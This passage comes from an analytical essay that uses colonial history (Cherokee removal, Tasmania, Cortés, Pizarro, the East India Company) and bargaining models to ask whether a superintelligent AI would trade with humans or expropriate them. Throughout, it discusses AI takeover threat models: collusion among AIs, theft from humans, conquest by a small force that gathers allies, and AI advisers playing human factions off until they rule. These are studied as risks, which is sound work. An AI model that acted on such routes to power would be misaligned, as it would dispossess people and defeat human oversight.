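If one AI rules everywhere or the AIs collude, people have nowhere to go, but the same inequality holds. Income now falls to s after a theft because people who have lost everything produce little. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that secure dictators tax moderately because they profit from their subjects' prosperity. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan.

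But an AI's patience also depends on how secure its power is. An AI that values next year's income at 0.95 of this year's, but has a 40% chance of losing power before then, will act as if δ were 0.57, so in the example it will steal. This is in tension with Assadi's argument, which relies on AIs expecting newer models to displace them.

Neither the skimming AI nor the taxing one pays for anything, so humans end up giving tribute. Thompson extends the reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if that raised their output. Caribbean sugar planters, however, often worked enslaved people to death because they could cheaply buy more.

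Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because other AIs are about to claim the same zinc. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on. Since that leaves little to steal, the AI may do better to pay in advance for zinc that people will make later, an idea Thompson draws from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If zinc is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring humans is worth 30, the AI will pay in advance when it values later delivery at 60% or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise, it leaves people alone at subsistence. But in this model the AI can steal only zinc, and can't seize the mine or force people to work there.

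Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if humans can't credibly punish the AI or flee, and the AI is too impatient to care about future income.

All of this assumes that the AI wants what humans produce and can't get it more easily without them. Thompson thinks so because of comparative advantage, which means being able to make something while giving up less of other things than a trading partner would, even if worse at making everything. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave it to them, so that it could use its computing power to design nanomachines.

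Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to raising $77 by selling the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo. He might value the cookie at more than $77, but he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, if a machine can produce for 50 cents the zinc a person makes in a day, nobody will pay that person more than 50 cents a day, which won't buy enough food. This is why *on comparative advantage and agi* asks how people without capital would survive once AI outcompetes their labour. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party keeps its land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's point that the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily more profitable to Europeans than the land they lived on.

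Thompson's own inequality shows how much depends on this. Suppose machines could run the mines without people, so that the AI's yearly income after a theft was 50 instead of 10. The AI would then skim or tax only if δ were at least 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible, so even a perfectly patient AI would take everything. Threats to flee or stop producing would lose their force because the AI would no longer need the people making them, and only punishment would still deter it.

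Thompson considers an AI that has no use for human goods. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, and if its projects harmed people, they could pay it to stop. But people can't pay an AI that wants nothing they have, and an AI with no use for their zinc may still want their land or electricity. The optimist must then rely on Assadi's argument, which works only if many AIs own property and believe they protect themselves by protecting human owners.

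## The pessimists' case: trade lasted while the weak were needed or dangerous

The conquered people who kept property in Mexico, India and northern China were mostly useful to their conquerors, and pessimists about AI think this is why they kept it. They claim that a stronger party treats a weaker one tolerably only while it wants the weaker party's work, goods or soldiers, or while the weaker party could hurt it badly.

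In the inequality R − C > T, the weaker party's usefulness keeps T high and its power to hurt keeps C high. If T and C both shrink, conquest is the better choice whenever R is worth collecting. The pessimists' claim therefore also requires that the weaker party hold something the stronger one wants, a condition they tend to leave unstated. A counterexample would be a people who were weak and useless to their conquerors but kept something valuable that they held.

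American treaties offer a rough test of whether the weak got better terms while they were dangerous. According to an encyclopedia article from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the early treaties were a pragmatic choice by powers that could not defeat the Indians. After 1812 the balance of population shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) describes using software to compare the language of around 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by harshness. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes. Demand for land was also rising then, so R probably rose while C fell, and the treaties can't separate the two effects.

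### Colonies that wanted workers and colonies that wanted land

The Spanish in central Mexico were few, and they wanted silver, food and tribute that only the inhabitants could supply in quantity. They exploited these people, often brutally, but also had a reason to keep them. As epidemics depopulated the countryside, Spanish officials gathered scattered survivors into compact towns, where they could more easily convert them and collect tribute. Many native communities kept some farmland, which they needed to pay that tribute.

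Settlers who wanted land often brought their own workers. Georgia's planters used enslaved African Americans, and Tasmania's sheep farmers used British convicts. Both groups had little need for the labour of the original inhabitants, who were living on the land the settlers wanted.

A people could also move from one position to the other. In the eighteenth century the Cherokees sold large numbers of deerskins to British merchants, and in 1814 several hundred Cherokees fought under Andrew Jackson against the Creeks. By 1830 the deerskin trade had dwindled, and the United States had much less need of native allies.

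### The Cherokees and the law

Assadi contrasts Jackson's removal of the Cherokees with Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging them to farm so that they would need less land. Jefferson's private letter of 1803, *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, makes the contrast look weaker. He promised peace and protection, but he also hoped that influential Indians would run up debts at government trading houses and give up land to pay them. He thought the Indians must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". If any tribe took up arms, he wrote, the government should seize all its land and drive the tribe across the Mississippi as an example to others.

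Jefferson expected the peaceful tribes either to become citizens or to move west. According to the National Park Service's *What Happened on the Trail of Tears?*, he also thought those that moved could serve as a buffer between American settlements and European territory. Jackson later described removal as completing a policy the government had pursued for nearly thirty years. The historian Jeffrey Ostler quotes this remark in *Trails of Tears, Plural* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Humanities*, and argues that removal was a national priority with broad support.

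The Cherokees did much of what Jefferson had asked. By 1828 they had their own writing system, a written constitution and a newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix. Wishart (1995), in *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal*, found that most Cherokee households were producing more food than they needed. But a settled farming nation with its own government had little reason to keep selling land, and Georgia wanted all of it. The federal government had promised Georgia in 1802 to end Indian land claims there. Gray and Jenkins (2023) report that the pressure for removal came from southern landowners and politicians, mostly in Georgia. The discovery of gold on Cherokee land in the late 1820s added to it. In May 1828 the Phoenix printed an estimate of what removing the Cherokees would cost.

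The Cherokees lost their land despite winning in the stronger party's highest court. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. Georgia had meanwhile extended its laws over the Cherokees and was letting settlers take up their land. In 1831 the Supreme Court called the Cherokees a "domestic dependent nation" and held that they had no standing to sue Georgia there. Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had arrested for living among the Cherokees, could sue because he was an American citizen. In Worcester v. Georgia (1832), the Court ruled that Georgia's laws against Cherokee self-government were unconstitutional. President Jackson would not enforce the ruling. In 1835 a minority faction signed a removal treaty that most of the nation opposed, and the Senate ratified it with one vote more than it needed.

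The army began rounding up about 19,000 Cherokees in May 1838. Ostler estimates that around 2,000 died in detention camps that summer and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the way west or shortly after arrival. A missionary doctor who travelled with them estimated more than 4,000 deaths, according to the National Park Service's *The Trail of Tears*. Cherokee authorities estimated 6,000, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cherokee die on Trail of Tears*. Gregg and Wishart (2012) estimated well below 4,000 in *The Price of Cherokee Removal*.

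Tribes that gave up their land didn't always keep the land they received in exchange. The Sauks and Mesquakies, whom the army had driven out of Illinois, moved across Iowa and then, in 1846, to a "permanent home" in Kansas. Settlers began to overrun it eight years later. There were 6,500 Sauks and Mesquakies in 1830 and 1,280 in 1860.

Ostler lists several peoples that the United States never tried to evict, including the Lumbees of North Carolina and the Shinnecocks of Long Island. In Michigan, only 651 of roughly 8,000 native people moved west, probably because fewer settlers wanted the land there. These groups were neither especially useful nor especially dangerous, so they are an exception to the pessimists' slogan. They are a weaker exception to the full claim, because they mostly held land in less demand.

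### Who gained from removal

Assadi considers removal irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States. It was also expensive. IBW21's *This Land Is Not Your Land* puts federal spending on removing all the eastern nations at $75 million by the end of the 1830s, and reports that removal took 40% of the federal budget in 1836. To recover the $75 million at its minimum price of $1.25 an acre, the government would have had to sell 60 million acres, compared with about 38 million in all of Georgia.

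But Georgia wanted the land more than the federal government did. The state distributed the Cherokee land within its borders to its own citizens by lottery, while the federal government paid for the treaty and the troops. Gregg and Wishart estimate that American taxpayers bore about 44% of the total social costs of removal. The largest cost to the Cherokees was the value of land for which they received no compensation, and most of that value passed to the new owners. The new owners took time to exploit the land. The 1840 census recorded corn harvests of about 120,000 to 469,000 bushels in Georgia's former Cherokee counties (Rozema 2012), compared with almost 1.5 million in Crawford County, further south.

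So Assadi may well be right about the United States as a whole, but Georgia gained more from removal than it paid. This is the cost-shifting problem again, though this time a state benefited rather than a band of settlers.

The argument about trust is harder to assess. Jefferson expected the seizure of one tribe's land to frighten the others into compliance, but Assadi thinks it made them more likely to fight. There is evidence for both. Battles became more frequent after the 1830s. Yet in 1851 more than 100 native nations in California signed treaties giving up about 66 million acres in return for reservations of 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the signatories lost the reservations too. People with no better option sometimes deal with a government they have every reason to distrust, which limits what that government loses by being untrustworthy. Spirling's dates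 also suggest American treaty terms had worsened before Jackson took office in 1829.

### Tasmania

Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the most plausible case in which total expropriation made sense for the conqueror. When the British founded their first official settlement there in 1803, nobody had counted the island's Aboriginal people, the palawa. In *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024) estimated the original population by working backwards from the number of survivors, with assumptions about disease, births and lost hunting grounds. Their models give a range of about 3,800 to 12,100, and their preferred estimate is around 7,000. They could account for only 311 people in January 1831. That is probably an undercount, but even from the lowest starting figure it implies a fall of about 92% in less than thirty years.

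The colonists had little need for palawa labour. Britain sent at least 73,500 convicts to the island over fifty years, and the government supplied them as cheap workers to free settlers with land grants. The palawa had regularly burned much of the best land to keep it as open grassland, which attracted kangaroos and wallabies and was also ideal for sheep.

As the flocks spread, the palawa first attacked the colonists' hunters, then the sheep, and later the shepherds' huts, where they often took flour. The government proclaimed martial law in 1828, and in late 1830 it sent more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts to sweep the settled districts. The conflict, which historians call the Black War, killed about 200 colonists and perhaps 800 palawa. Direct violence accounts for only a minority of palawa deaths. Introduced disease and hunger caused many of the others, and a collapse in births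 reduced the population further.

The palawa were dangerous, but that didn't save them. They could make sheep farming expensive, but they couldn't make their removal cost more than the pastures were worth. Their raids may even have strengthened the case for removal by making coexistence less attractive to the colonists. The power to hurt protects a weaker party only if the stronger party can't easily destroy that power and can expect restraint to end the attacks.

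From 1830 George Augustus Robinson, who ran a mission station, travelled the island with a small party of palawa and persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government exiled them to a series of small islands and finally Flinders Island. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart count 161 deaths there in the decade from 1832, and only seven births of babies who lived to their first birthday. By 1847 only 47 of the exiles were left. They had rations and some medical care, so the exile was not a plan to kill them all, but the University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country* describes poverty and draconian control.

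Assadi's version of this history in the AXRP interview needs several corrections. The place of exile was Flinders Island, not "Baffin Island", which is in Arctic Canada. Assadi also describes the Tasmanians as "basically extinct", though the interview does mention one surviving community, the descendants of Aboriginal women and seal hunters. Not every survivor went to Flinders Island. In 1831 at least 25 palawa women were living with sealers on other islands, and a few more people of palawa descent were in settlers' households. Thousands of Tasmanians identify as Aboriginal today, and the community has reconstructed a language, palawa kani, from surviving records. The pattern of survival is a grim fit with the pessimists' claim, since many of the women whose families survived had been taken by sealers for sex and labour.

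Assadi also writes that the Tasmanians had lost almost all their technology and were like people from half a million years ago. They did stop using some tools, such as bone points, during their long isolation. Assadi acknowledges that scholars dispute whether they could still start a fire. But they used fire to manage whole landscapes, which was partly why the colonists wanted the land.

The colonists in Tasmania could have negotiated with the palawa much earlier, although Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the palawa had no authorities to negotiate with. Of the corrections to Assadi's account, this one matters most for AI. Many palawa spoke English by the 1820s, stockmen traded bread and sugar to palawa women for sex, and Robinson talked most of the survivors into giving themselves up. The colonists had little reason to negotiate earlier because they already had workers and expected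 to get the land.

### What happens when people stop being the prize

*AGI & War* applies this reasoning to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all human work. It argues that the price of labour would then fall to the cost of running an AI, while natural resources would become relatively expensive. People would live off their property, and property is much easier to steal than people are to control. An invader could kill the inhabitants, install copies of its own AIs and go on trading with the territory much as before.

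Suppose a country earns 100 a year, and an invader would destroy a third of the income from the country's property. The invader could extract only 10 a year from the inhabitants' labour, because they would resist or flee. The numbers are invented, and the cost of the war is spread over the years.

| | People do the work | Machines do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Income from labour | 70 | 0 |
| Cost of running machines | 0 | 10 |
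| Income from property | 30 | 90 |
| R, what the invader keeps | 20 + 10 = 30 | 60 |
| C, war and occupation | 20 | 20 |
| T, the invader's gain from trade | 15 | 15 |
| R − C | 10 | 40 |
| Better choice for the invader | Trade | Conquest |

Conquest now pays because a larger share of the country's income comes from things the invader can keep. The invader is no stronger or crueller than before, and trade is worth just as much. To make trade the better choice again, the cost of war would have to rise from 20 to more than 45.

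Defenders could have AIs too, and a chip factory is easier to wreck than a copper mine. Small oil states are a partial test, since most of their wealth already comes from the ground. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, partly for its oil, and an American-led coalition drove it out the next year. Other small oil states have kept their independence for decades, often with a powerful protector. Valuable resources do seem to tempt invaders, but an invader also has to consider other countries that may step in. The argument in *AGI & War* applies to people as much as machines, because a human government with enough AI would face the same temptation as a superintelligence.

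### What comparative advantage leaves out

Comparative advantage would still operate in such a world. Suppose an AI can either check 100 invoices or fix 1,000 software bugs in an hour, while a person can check one invoice or fix one bug. The AI gives up ten bug fixes for every invoice it checks, and the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person checks invoices and the AI fixes between one and ten bugs in return for each invoice.

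At best, then, an hour of human work earns ten bug fixes, which the AI can produce in 36 seconds. If an hour of AI time costs $1, the person makes at most one cent an hour. If computing power is so scarce that an hour of AI time costs $2,000, the person could make $20. Optimists about human wages are in effect counting on this kind of scarcity. The theorem doesn't establish whether the wage will buy enough food, and AIs may be bidding for the land and energy needed to produce it.

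Comparative advantage implies that people who trade freely do at least as well as they would on their own, but that guarantees little to someone who has no land to live on. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something after cars and tractors arrived, yet the world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has about 90% fewer.

The theorem also compares trading with being left alone, and leaves out robbery. It shows only that T can be greater than zero, but peace requires T to be at least R − C. Georgia's settlers could have kept buying surplus corn from Cherokee farmers, but they took the farms instead.

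### Owners who do no work

The obvious reply is that many people in modern societies are no longer needed but still own property. Pensioners hold a large share of the wealth in many rich countries, and younger workers don't rob them. Assadi speculates that AIs might want to retire too, but is reluctant to rely on the comparison because people have special norms about the old. Pensioners also vote, and most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

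A child with a trust fund, or a foreigner who owns shares, is a better example. Neither can vote, and neither has to work, yet the courts routinely protect both. This is good evidence against the pessimists' claim as a general rule about property, because owners under a settled legal system don't have to keep proving their usefulness. But these owners are scattered among millions of others who hold the same kinds of assets under the same law, and officials would gain little by singling them out. The Cherokees, by contrast, held a large, valuable territory as a separate nation, and most Georgians could be sure that nobody would ever treat them as Cherokees. Humans who owned much of the Earth in an economy run by AIs could resemble either group.

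Humans might also try to remain useful. Assadi suggests that people could keep a place in the economy by receiving upgrades or living as digital copies of themselves. Filan expects AIs to be much easier to upgrade than people. Assadi answers that humans would only need to be capable enough to take part in whatever new forms of cooperation AIs develop, even if they were not the cheapest workers. That may be achievable, but it would not help people who don't want to be upgraded or copied.

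Humans could also try to stay dangerous. Assadi notes that insurgents often do serious damage to armies they can't defeat, and Filan adds that the more valuable the AIs' property becomes, the more there is for humans to wreck. But Filan also acknowledges that AIs might be far better at protecting what they own. And as the palawa found, being able to do some damage can give the stronger side another reason to act against the weaker one.

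Another reply is that technology makes trade easier as well as conquest. If AI halves the cost of seizing a mine but also makes it much easier to agree terms with the owners and monitor the deal, trade could remain the better choice. This is a fair objection to the assumption that a wider gap in power must favour war, but it holds only while the owners have something to offer besides the mine. If they don't, easier negotiation mostly helps the stronger side settle on the lowest payment they will accept for it.

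Assadi also told Filan that if humans denied AIs all rights and lost the war that followed, humans might "end up like the Cherokees", with less than they were owed but still something. The Cherokee Nation does survive, with about 450,000 citizens today according to Ostler, but the Cherokees lost their homeland and thousands of lives in the late 1830s.

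## How often the strong conquered, and with how small a force

People picked Tlaxcala, Hyderabad, the Cherokees and Tasmania as examples in this debate to support their arguments. A fairer test is to take every country outside Europe and see which ones Europeans took over. The economists Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) did this in *Who was colonized and when?*. An earlier version of the study, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein 2012), covered 111 countries with more than half a million people each. Western European powers colonized 92 of them, or 83%, at some point between 1463 and 1937.

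That is a high rate, but it measures political control, not expropriation or killing. India counts as colonized even though many of its princes kept their palaces. The rate also doesn't show how long trade sometimes lasted before conquest. The Portuguese built a trading fort at Elmina, in what is now Ghana, in 1482, but Britain did not annex the inland kingdom of Asante until the start of the twentieth century.

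### The countries that escaped

Eleven of the other 19 countries came under somebody else's rule. Russia ruled Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Japan ruled South Korea and Taiwan, and China's Qing dynasty ruled Mongolia. Black settlers from the United States founded Liberia and dominated the people already living there. That leaves Afghanistan, China, Iran, Japan, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

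Most of these eight were old states with sizeable armies. Afghanistan and Nepal were mountainous and had no coast, and the Arabian interior had little that Europeans wanted before the discovery of oil. Some also lay between rival empires, as Thailand did between the British in Burma and the French in Indochina. Few of the eight stayed fully independent. China, Japan, Iran, Thailand and the Ottoman Empire all signed unequal treaties, and Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign policy from 1879 to 1919.

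Ertan and colleagues used regressions to find out how colonized countries differed from the rest. Their three measures of early development were how long a country's people had farmed, how long they had lived under states, and which technologies, such as writing, ploughs, steel and firearms, they used by 1500. They also included latitude, malaria, and distance by sea and land from a port in north-western France.

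Countries with more early development were less likely to be colonized, and those that were colonized tended to hold out longer. The same was true of countries far from Europe or far from the equator. Distance over land deterred colonizers roughly 11 to 16 times as much as the same distance by sea. Malaria delayed colonization but did not clearly prevent it.

Early development, geography and malaria together account for a little over half of the variation in which countries became colonies. Early development alone accounts for about a quarter, and geography and malaria without it account for about half. In the 2016 abstract, Ertan and colleagues report that the effect of early development holds up better than the others when the sample changes. But among the colonized countries of Asia and Africa, early development alone explains only about 7% of the variation in when they were colonized,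 compared with nearly a quarter among all colonized countries. Part of the overall result probably reflects the contrast between Eurasia and the Americas.

So societies were better able to resist conquest when their technology was close to the conqueror's or they were hard to reach. Neither would protect humans much against a superintelligence, which would be far ahead of them and would run on computers connected to their own. Being close in technology might still matter in a slow takeoff, when the gap would be small for a while.

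### Expeditions that nobody remembers

The 92 colonized countries amount to fewer than 92 independent cases. The study uses present-day borders, many of which the colonizers drew, so a single conquest can count many times. Spain's American empire, for example, became more than a dozen countries. The cases also involve the same few powers, which copied one another's methods.

Famous conquests overstate how often the strong conquered, because failures rarely become famous. In 1528 the Spanish commander Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida, and only four of them eventually reached Mexico City. Peaceful trade attracts even less attention than failure. Portuguese merchants settled at Macau in the 1550s, paid rent to the Chinese authorities, and stayed on China's terms for nearly three centuries.

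A list of successes can show that a small force could conquer, but estimating how likely it was to succeed requires counting the failed attempts too. Both the possibility and the likelihood matter for AI. If many AIs had the chance to try for power, even a method that usually failed could be dangerous.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about what is possible. He was responding to the idea that an AI starting in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need to become stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. Three conquests from the early sixteenth century suggested to him that it would not. Kokotajlo gives these figures:

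| Conqueror | His own force | Opponent | Local help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the final siege | Aztec empire of several million | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege | Took the capital in about two years |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Seized the emperor at their first meeting; resistance lasted until 1572 |
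| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 men | Ports and states around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, who also helped to garrison the ports | Took several strategic ports, but no empire |

Kokotajlo thinks technology was part of the explanation, but probably not enough on its own. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He suggests they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Europeans had gained from experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century building forts down the coast of Africa. The Inca emperor Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone like Pizarro, and walked into an ambush.

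Kokotajlo concludes from this that a small force with better technology and more cunning, "but not that much better", can occasionally conquer a large region quickly. An AI might therefore need only better software for drones, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda. It might not need a long lead, since an AI slightly better than its rivals could still win.

He rejects the charge that he cherry-picked the cases. All three men came from the same small corner of Europe within a few decades, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. He also predicted from the first two that there would be a third, and only then found Albuquerque. But he was looking for another success, and such a search would miss failures like Narváez. The men's shared background also makes the cases less independent. Pizarro's victory is weaker evidence if he won partly by copying Cortés.

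Albuquerque was also less successful than Kokotajlo suggests. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan to control the Indian Ocean's trade by 1513. But that year Albuquerque attacked Aden, the port guarding the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed to take it. Spices kept reaching the Mediterranean through the Red Sea, and that trade had largely recovered by the middle of the century.

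### How much did disease do?

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that smallpox, not skill, had brought down the American empires. Europeans carried diseases to which they had some immunity and Native Americans had none, and these eventually killed most of the native population. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books.

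Kokotajlo's replies work best for Mexico. He points out that smallpox struck the capital only after Cortés had seized the emperor, won allies and fled the city. The disease killed Cortés's allies too, and the survivors in the city fought hard to defend it. Albuquerque got no help from disease.

An epidemic that hits both sides can still favour the one whose leaders survive. The epidemic that reduced the number of defenders Cortés faced also killed the new Aztec emperor, Cuitlahuac, within months of his taking power. It also killed one of the main lords of Tlaxcala, Cortés's ally, and Cortés got to approve the successor.

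Disease mattered even more in Peru. Historians usually attribute the deaths of the Inca emperor and his heir, a few years before Pizarro arrived, to an epidemic, probably of smallpox. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne, and Atahualpa had just won it when Pizarro reached him. Without the epidemic, Pizarro might have faced a united empire.

So Kokotajlo probably should have kept the caveat, though it weakens his argument less than it seems to. Civil wars and disputed successions are common without epidemics, and either can give an outsider an opportunity. But the caveat does mean that the conquests don't show what a modest advantage achieves against a stable society. Disease may also explain why the conquest lasted. Kokotajlo suggested that it may have helped the Spanish betray their allies after the Aztec capital fell.

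It's also debatable whether the Spanish edge was modest. Horses, steel weapons and close-order fighting were old in Europe and Asia but new to the Incas. When Pizarro's 168 men captured Atahualpa, they killed thousands of his followers without losing one of their own, by the Spaniards' own account. After a later talk by Kokotajlo, Daniel Filan suggested that armour the Aztecs could not pierce was, in a sense, a godlike power. Kokotajlo replied, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that Cortés's men were nearly wiped out several times. That seems right for Mexico, but in Peru the Spanish advantage in open battle was very large, at least until the Incas learned to fight in places where horses were little use.

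### Whose conquest was it?

At least 98% of the army that took the Aztec capital was native, by Kokotajlo's own figures. Many historians would say this changes what the case is about. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that Cortés was not an exceptional genius, since seizing a ruler and recruiting the ruler's enemies were standard Spanish practice by then. The Spaniards also depended heavily on native warriors and on African auxiliaries, whom traditional accounts mostly leave out. Restall attributes the outcome mainly to disease, the disunity of native peoples and steel weapons.

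The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades, and in 1521 they could reasonably have thought that they were using the Spaniards to win. A large coalition overthrew the empire and a small group within the coalition ended up in charge, so "500 men conquered an empire" is a misleading summary.

Kokotajlo accepts most of this and builds it into his argument. He describes a takeover as a diplomatic process, in which the newcomer persuades people to obey by beating rivals one at a time and by offering a more convincing focal point than other claimants to power. Each victory brings in allies for the next. A simple way to write this is

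**Fₙ = F₀ × gⁿ**

The size of a newcomer's force after a series of victories depends on its starting size and how much each victory multiplies it, once losses and new allies are counted. If each victory doubles the force, 500 men become 128,000 after eight victories. Starting with 1,000 men would get there only one victory sooner. If the force instead loses a tenth of its men in each victory and gains no allies, the 500 shrink to about 215 after eight victories.

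In reply to Kokotajlo, one commenter compared this to an epidemic. Once the newcomer's advantage passes a threshold, the size of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage. In the formula, the threshold is g = 1. Weapons and skill raise g by reducing losses, but in Mexico g rose far above 1 because so many people hated the Aztecs and were willing to fight them.

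Invaders gained most from a centralised state with resentful subjects or rival heirs. The Aztecs and Incas ruled large populations through a capital, a ruler and a system of tribute, so the Spanish could seize the ruler and capital and keep using the tribute system. Division helped invaders less where there was no central government. The Maya had many small states and no single capital to seize, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no central ruler, kept much of their land until the late nineteenth century. Modern countries are highly centralised, and many have plenty of resentful citizens, so the Aztec case may be more relevant to them than the Maya one.

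### Why Europeans stayed on the coast

In Asia, Europeans spent centuries at the edges of much stronger states. The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia or Africa until the industrial era. The Portuguese, Dutch and English usually deferred to powerful local rulers. These Europeans could dominate some sea routes partly because the rulers of the great land empires cared much more about land than about the sea.

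The economic historian Philip Hoffman gives technology a larger role. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he argues that European rulers fought one another so often, and spent so much on war, that they improved gunpowder technology (including warships and fortifications) faster than anyone else. Sharman replies that the expeditions Europeans sent overseas were small, often private, and very unlike the armies that fought in Europe.

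Some of this disagreement is about dates. By Hoffman's figures, Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. The Portuguese had better-armed ships than most of their opponents in the Indian Ocean, as his theory predicts. But Sharman's account fits the first three centuries better on land. Ming China's fleets drove off Portuguese ships in the 1520s, and Omani forces took Muscat back from the Portuguese in 1650.

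Africa shows that division among the weaker side was not enough for conquest, because an invader also had to get there and survive. West Africa had many competing states, and Europeans traded with them for centuries, often paying rent for their forts. Malaria and yellow fever killed so many newcomers that a march inland was hardly worth attempting, and African armies were also a serious obstacle. Quinine, steamships and much better guns changed this in the nineteenth century.

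### The East India Company and AI advisers

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has applied the Indian case to AI. In *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025), a conversation on the podcast of the investment firm a16z, he says his main worry is "the AI playing us off each other", as the East India Company did with the provinces of India, until people realise that it controls the country. The wording comes from a machine transcript of a rebroadcast, CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*.

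The Company's history supports the comparison. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire, then near the height of its power. It lost, begged the emperor's pardon and paid a large fine. By the 1750s the empire had broken up into competing states. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against the Bengal ruler's army of perhaps 50,000. Clive had already made a deal with one of that army's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his troops and became the new ruler. Eight years later the Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for more Indian soldiers.

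European weapons and training had also improved over those seventy years, so Indian disunity doesn't fully explain the change. But the Company was still vastly outnumbered, and it could not have won at Plassey without allies inside Bengal. More broadly, Europeans could conquer with small forces of their own where a divided society supplied them with soldiers, money and information. They usually stayed on the coast and traded where a strong state denied them that help.

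The rulers who helped the Company may have acted sensibly. In 1799 Hyderabad's troops joined the British against the neighbouring state of Mysore, a dangerous rival. Hyderabad was already under British protection, and it gained territory from the victory. Each ruler could be better off accepting the Company's help whatever the others did, even though the Company's rise left them all worse off.

AI companies and governments could face a similar choice. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down the rebels. In this scenario, an AI useful enough that each side feared doing without it would not have to build an army, just as Cortés did not have to bring one.

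Humans have some advantages that the Aztecs and Incas lacked. Atahualpa had not heard what Cortés did to Moctezuma after Moctezuma let him in, but anyone can now read about it. Humans will also have worked with weaker AIs for years before meeting a much stronger one. If Kokotajlo is right that the conquistadors were so effective because of their experience, this should help humans a good deal. It would help less if AIs learned about people faster than people learned about AIs, and today's AIs have already trained on a large part of what humans have written.

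The weaker side can also try to exploit divisions among the strong. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Narváez to Mexico to arrest Cortés, with about twice as many men as Cortés had. According to Spanish accounts, the captive emperor Moctezuma secretly exchanged messages with Narváez. But Cortés defeated Narváez within weeks and recruited most of his men, so Moctezuma lost the chance to play one Spaniard against the other.

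## Why bargains fail when power is shifting

Moctezuma also tried to buy the Spaniards off. By Cortés's account, Moctezuma sent gold and offered a yearly tribute if they would stay away from his capital. Cortés kept coming, and the siege that ended the war destroyed most of a city he had wanted to keep. A large enough tribute, reliably paid, might have left both men better off.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) treated cases like this as the central puzzle about war. Fighting is destructive and risky, so two rational sides should prefer to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce and avoid the losses. A war therefore needs more explanation than that one side expected to gain by fighting. The pepper company with better guns expected to gain from conquest, but a tribute was even better for it.

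### The bargaining range

Suppose sides A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war does damage worth a to A and b to B. A can expect p − a from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it prefers peace as long as A's share is below p + b. Any split that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than war.

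This bargaining range is a + b wide, the amount the war would waste. In the valley example, where the settlers had a 70% chance of winning, p is 0.7 and a and b are both 0.1, so the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. A throne or a sacred site is hard to divide, but the side that gets it can usually pay the other for it. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if nobody could divide the prize, the two sides could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots, with each side as likely to win the draw as it would be to win the war. But the loser could still start the war.

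Bargaining can also fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the two armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

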